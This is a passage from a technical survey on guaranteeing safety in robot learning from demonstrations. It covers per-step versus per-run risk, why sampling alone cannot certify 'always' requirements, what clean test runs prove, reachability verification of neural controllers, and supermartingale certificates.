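Zhou and Li's PCTL formulas limit the risk of a violation over a whole run, while the stochastic temporal logic of Kyriakis and colleagues limits the risk at each step. In their small grid, Kyriakis and colleagues allowed a 10% chance of being too close to the hole at each step of a ten-step horizon. If the risk were 10% at every step and the steps were independent, only about 35% of runs (0.9¹⁰) would stay safe throughout.

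If exactly 10% of runs are in violation at each of ten steps, the share that stays safe throughout can range from 90%, when the same runs are in violation every time, to zero, when a different 10% fail at each step. A robot that is near a hole at one step is probably still near it at the next, so violations in a grid tend to cluster in the same runs, and the share of safe runs should be higher than if violations were independent. If the hole traps the robot, the per-step and per-run limits are the same, because the chance of being in the hole at the last step is the chance of ever having fallen in. A designer who doesn't know how the violations are related can still guarantee a per-run limit of 10% over ten steps by limiting each step to 1%, since the chance of at least one violation is never more than the sum of the chances at each step.

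Long runs make the difference larger. The table gives the share of runs that stay safe if the steps are independent.

| Risk per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.9% | 0.003% | practically none |
| 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A robot that runs forever with a constant, independent, nonzero risk of violating the requirement at each step will eventually violate it. An "always" requirement with no deadline can therefore be met only if the risk is zero or shrinks over time, for example because the robot moves away from the hazard.

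Zero risk is often impossible. In Puranic's random grids, 20% of moves go in a direction the robot did not choose, so a long enough series of slips could carry it from almost any cell into an obstacle. No policy that keeps the robot moving can rule this out. A shield that treated every slip as possible would have no safe action to allow at the start, so the designer would have to accept a limit on the risk per run instead.

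### Why samples alone can't guarantee an invariant

Computing any of these risks requires transition probabilities. An agent that lacks them has to learn from samples, and Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, determined which LTL formulas it can learn with a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. For any chosen ε and δ, a PAC algorithm must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. It must do so in every environment of a given size, using a number of samples at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

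They proved that this is possible exactly when a fixed number of steps is enough to determine whether a run satisfies the formula. "Stay safe for 100 steps" meets this condition, but "always stay safe" and "eventually reach the goal" do not.

The reason is visible in two small worlds that differ in one respect. An agent starts in state g and has two actions. In one world, the first action leads to a good state h with probability p, and the second leads to a bad state q with probability p. In the other world, the two actions are swapped. Otherwise the agent stays in g. Suppose the requirement is never to reach q. An agent that always picks the right action satisfies it with certainty, whereas one that always picks the wrong action will eventually end up in q. Until the agent has seen a move out of g, the worlds look identical and it can only guess. The chance of seeing no such move in N attempts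 is (1 − p)ᴺ, so a guarantee requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, the agent needs 22 samples if p is 0.1, 230 if p is 0.01, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The agent doesn't know p, and p can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed number of samples is enough.

A deadline solves the problem because transitions that are too rare to notice are then unlikely to happen in time to matter. If the agent only has to avoid q for 100 steps, and the designer accepts 5 percentage points of extra risk, even the wrong action is acceptable when p is below about 0.0005. For every larger p, about 4,500 samples are enough in this example.

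Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on the task of reaching h, with up to 100,000 samples. As they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every environment, but it doesn't imply that any particular learned policy is unsafe. It also concerns agents that learn only from sampled transitions, while a demonstration can also reflect the expert's knowledge. If an expert who knows the two worlds always picks the first action, an observer can infer that this action is the safe one without seeing a move out of g. This inference works only if the expert has that knowledge, which the recordings can't confirm.

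### Knowledge that restores a guarantee

One remedy Yang and colleagues describe is to know a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. If every possible transition in the example has a probability of at least 0.01, 230 samples are enough. The bound has to come from engineering knowledge, because data can't rule out a transition rarer than any seen so far. Another remedy is to know how long the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour.

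Knowing which transitions are possible can help even more. If the designer knows that the second action can lead to q and the first can't, the agent needs no samples to choose correctly. A shield uses this information to compute its safe states, and it is enough whenever some policy has zero risk, but not when every action carries some risk. Suppose both actions can lead to either h or q, but one leads to h nine times as often as to q, and the other does the reverse. The possible transitions are then the same in both worlds, so the agent again has to wait for moves out of g that may be arbitrarily rare.

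A designer can also settle for a weaker guarantee. Some algorithms return a policy together with the smallest ε they can establish in the time available, though this ε may be 1, which guarantees nothing. Others change the meaning of the formula. Manganaris and colleagues consider discounted LTL, in which later events count for less, a promising starting point because it avoids the impossibility result. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an event 500 steps away has less than 1% of the weight of one now. This weighting may be reasonable for a performance goal, but a collision after 500 steps is as harmful as one at the start.

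### What clean test runs show

A designer can also stop the learning, fix the policy and test it. If the policy violates the requirement in a share v of its runs, the chance of n independent runs without a violation is (1 − v)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest v that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 100 clean runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3%. This also weakens several results from earlier sections. The small vehicles that Vishwakarma and colleagues trained with a barrier condition had no collisions in 20 hardware runs per version, but each version's collision rate could still be almost 14%. The soup-serving arm succeeded in all 30 trials but could have a failure rate of up to 9.5%. Showing that a robot fails in fewer than one run in 10,000 requires about 30,000 clean runs, which would take 208 days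 at ten minutes per run.

The calculation also depends on how the tester chose the runs. Zhou and Li's 10,000 safe demonstrations would suggest a violation rate below 0.03%, but the expert's policy has a violation rate of 24.6%, so the demonstrations can't have been an unfiltered sample of that policy's full-length runs. Selecting policies causes a similar error. A policy with a 3% violation rate passes a 100-run test only about 5% of the time, but if a designer tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%. The designer should therefore test the chosen policy again on new runs.

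Like the demonstrations that Puranic describes, test runs cover only some conditions, and the bound applies only to the mix of conditions tested. If the robot later faces icier floors or works for longer at a time, its violation rate may be higher. For example, after 100 test runs without a violation, the violation rate could still be 26% over shifts ten times as long, even if each part of the shift resembles a test run.

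Puranic and colleagues tested LfD-STL's policies by running them instead of verifying them. Their original experiments assumed no uncertainty in sensing or movement, so one run from the fixed start shows everything a deterministic policy will do from there. In the later random grids, the measured success rate of about 81% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. But the grids were small and the probability of a slip was known, so a model checker could have computed the exact chance of a collision from every cell.

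### Verifying a neural policy

When a neural network controls a continuous system, the states can't be checked one by one, so reachability tools start with a set of possible initial states and compute a larger set that contains every state the system could reach at each moment. If this set never touches the unsafe region, every run from those initial states is safe for the period covered. An overlap may be inconclusive, because the set also contains states the system can't reach. This excess can grow at each step until the set is too large to be useful.

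An annual competition tests such tools on complete control loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks, all of which supplied the equations of motion. The table shows some of the results.

| Controlled system | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car behind a braking car | Keep a safe distance for 5 seconds | All four tools verified it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
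| Pendulum, cloned controller | Keep the angle in range from 0.5 to 1 second | Three tools verified it |
| Airplane, cloned controller | Keep position and angles in range for 2 seconds | Three tools found violations |
| Quadrotor with 12 state variables | Reach a height and stay there, within 5 seconds | Two tools verified it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Docking spacecraft | Respect a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 seconds | No tool settled it |

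Imitation needs a separate check because the same kind of training produced one cloned controller that met its requirement and another that could break its own within 0.7 seconds. The pendulum result also depended on details of the model. The fourth tool, which modeled the network as adjusting its output continuously instead of 20 times a second, found a violation.

These are zero-risk guarantees, but only for the given equations, initial states and period. In the quadrotor benchmark, one tool could complete its proof only after shrinking the range of starting values by a factor of 100 in each of six dimensions. The controllers had at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The set of solved problems was almost the same as in 2025. Training a controller to tolerate uncertainty about the robot's state can make it easier to verify. For a robot that had to avoid an obstacle, one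 tool took 2.3 seconds to verify such a controller and 412 seconds to verify an ordinary one.

Verification tools can handle much larger networks when they check only how a network's outputs depend on its inputs, without the surrounding system. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on benchmarks that included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The benchmarks for neural certificates of control systems had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, and one for the stability of neural controllers had 275 parameters. The tools are improving quickly. Two researchers built the second-placed entry in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

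Rounding is a further complication because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a real network's output varies slightly with the software that runs it. The organisers therefore had to decide how to treat counterexamples that missed the exact output condition by no more than 0.0001. A designer can avoid such borderline cases by requiring a small safety margin.

Modern robot policies are often transformers or diffusion models, which Manganaris and colleagues say can be opaque to current analysers. Developers can still use falsification, which searches for a run that violates the safety requirement, or monitor the robot while it acts. Falsification scales better because one violating run is enough to show that a policy is unsafe, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the policy is safe.

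### Certificates for random systems

Reachability tools usually account for bounded disturbances, but not for how likely they are. A supermartingale certificate can bound the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. It is a function that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and doesn't increase on average from one step to the next. The bound is the function's value at the initial state.

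Take a robot on a narrow path, three steps from a cliff. Each move takes it one step away with probability 0.8 and one step closer with probability 0.2. At distance d, let V(d) = 0.25ᵈ, which is 1 at the cliff. Its expected value after one move is

0.8 × 0.25ᵈ⁺¹ + 0.2 × 0.25ᵈ⁻¹ = 0.25ᵈ,

the same as before. The chance that the robot ever falls is therefore at most 0.25³, or about 1.6%, however long it walks. This is a per-run limit without a deadline, and proving it requires checking only one move from each position.

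The certificate depends on the slip probability, which a designer may know only roughly. If the chance of moving towards the cliff is at most 0.25, the function (1/3)ᵈ works for every value in that range and gives a limit of 3.7%. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, automate this kind of reasoning for continuous states and actions. They treat the unknown parameters as part of the state so that existing certificate methods apply. They tested their algorithms, which require polynomial models, on random walks. The resulting strategies may take the parameter values as inputs, in which case a robot would have to measure how slippery the floor is before using them.

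Reinforcement learning might supply certificates as a by-product. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove that for suitable rewards, if a policy satisfies an LTL formula with probability 1, its value function can be turned into a certificate. An algorithm could therefore learn the value function and then check the certificate's conditions. So far, the researchers have tested this on a finite grid, where they computed the value functions exactly. If a neural network approximated the value function, small errors could break the conditions in some states, and checking the conditions still requires knowing the system's dynamics. The method also can't certify a policy with an unavoidable 2% risk of violating the formula.

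### Which approaches can use verification

A designer can verify an LfD-STL policy after training if a model is available and the policy is small enough. But the method has no step for repairing a policy that fails verification. The designer could grade the violating run as a bad demonstration and train again, although the new penalty might be too small to change the policy.

Constraint methods can include verification in the learning loop, as Zhou and Li do by checking every candidate and feeding the counterexamples back. Replacing their model checker with a reachability tool would extend the idea to neural controllers, but at 58 minutes per check, 50 candidates for the quadrotor would take two days. Methods that only add the formula to the training loss need a separate check at the end, as LfD-STL does.

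Shields are the best match for current tools because the proof only has to cover the shield and its model of the world, so the policy can be a transformer of any size. A learned barrier function with a few thousand parameters is also within the range of the competition's benchmarks, but a policy that reads camera images generally isn't. The remaining weakness is the model, since a shield that underestimates a car's stopping distance will allow unsafe actions even if its software is proved correct.

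A verifier can check a policy against an inferred specification, but the proof is only as useful as the inferred formula. If the learner omits an "always", as happened in the tests by Fahim and colleagues, a verifier could correctly conclude that a robot satisfies the formula even though it starts on solid ground and falls into a hole one step later.
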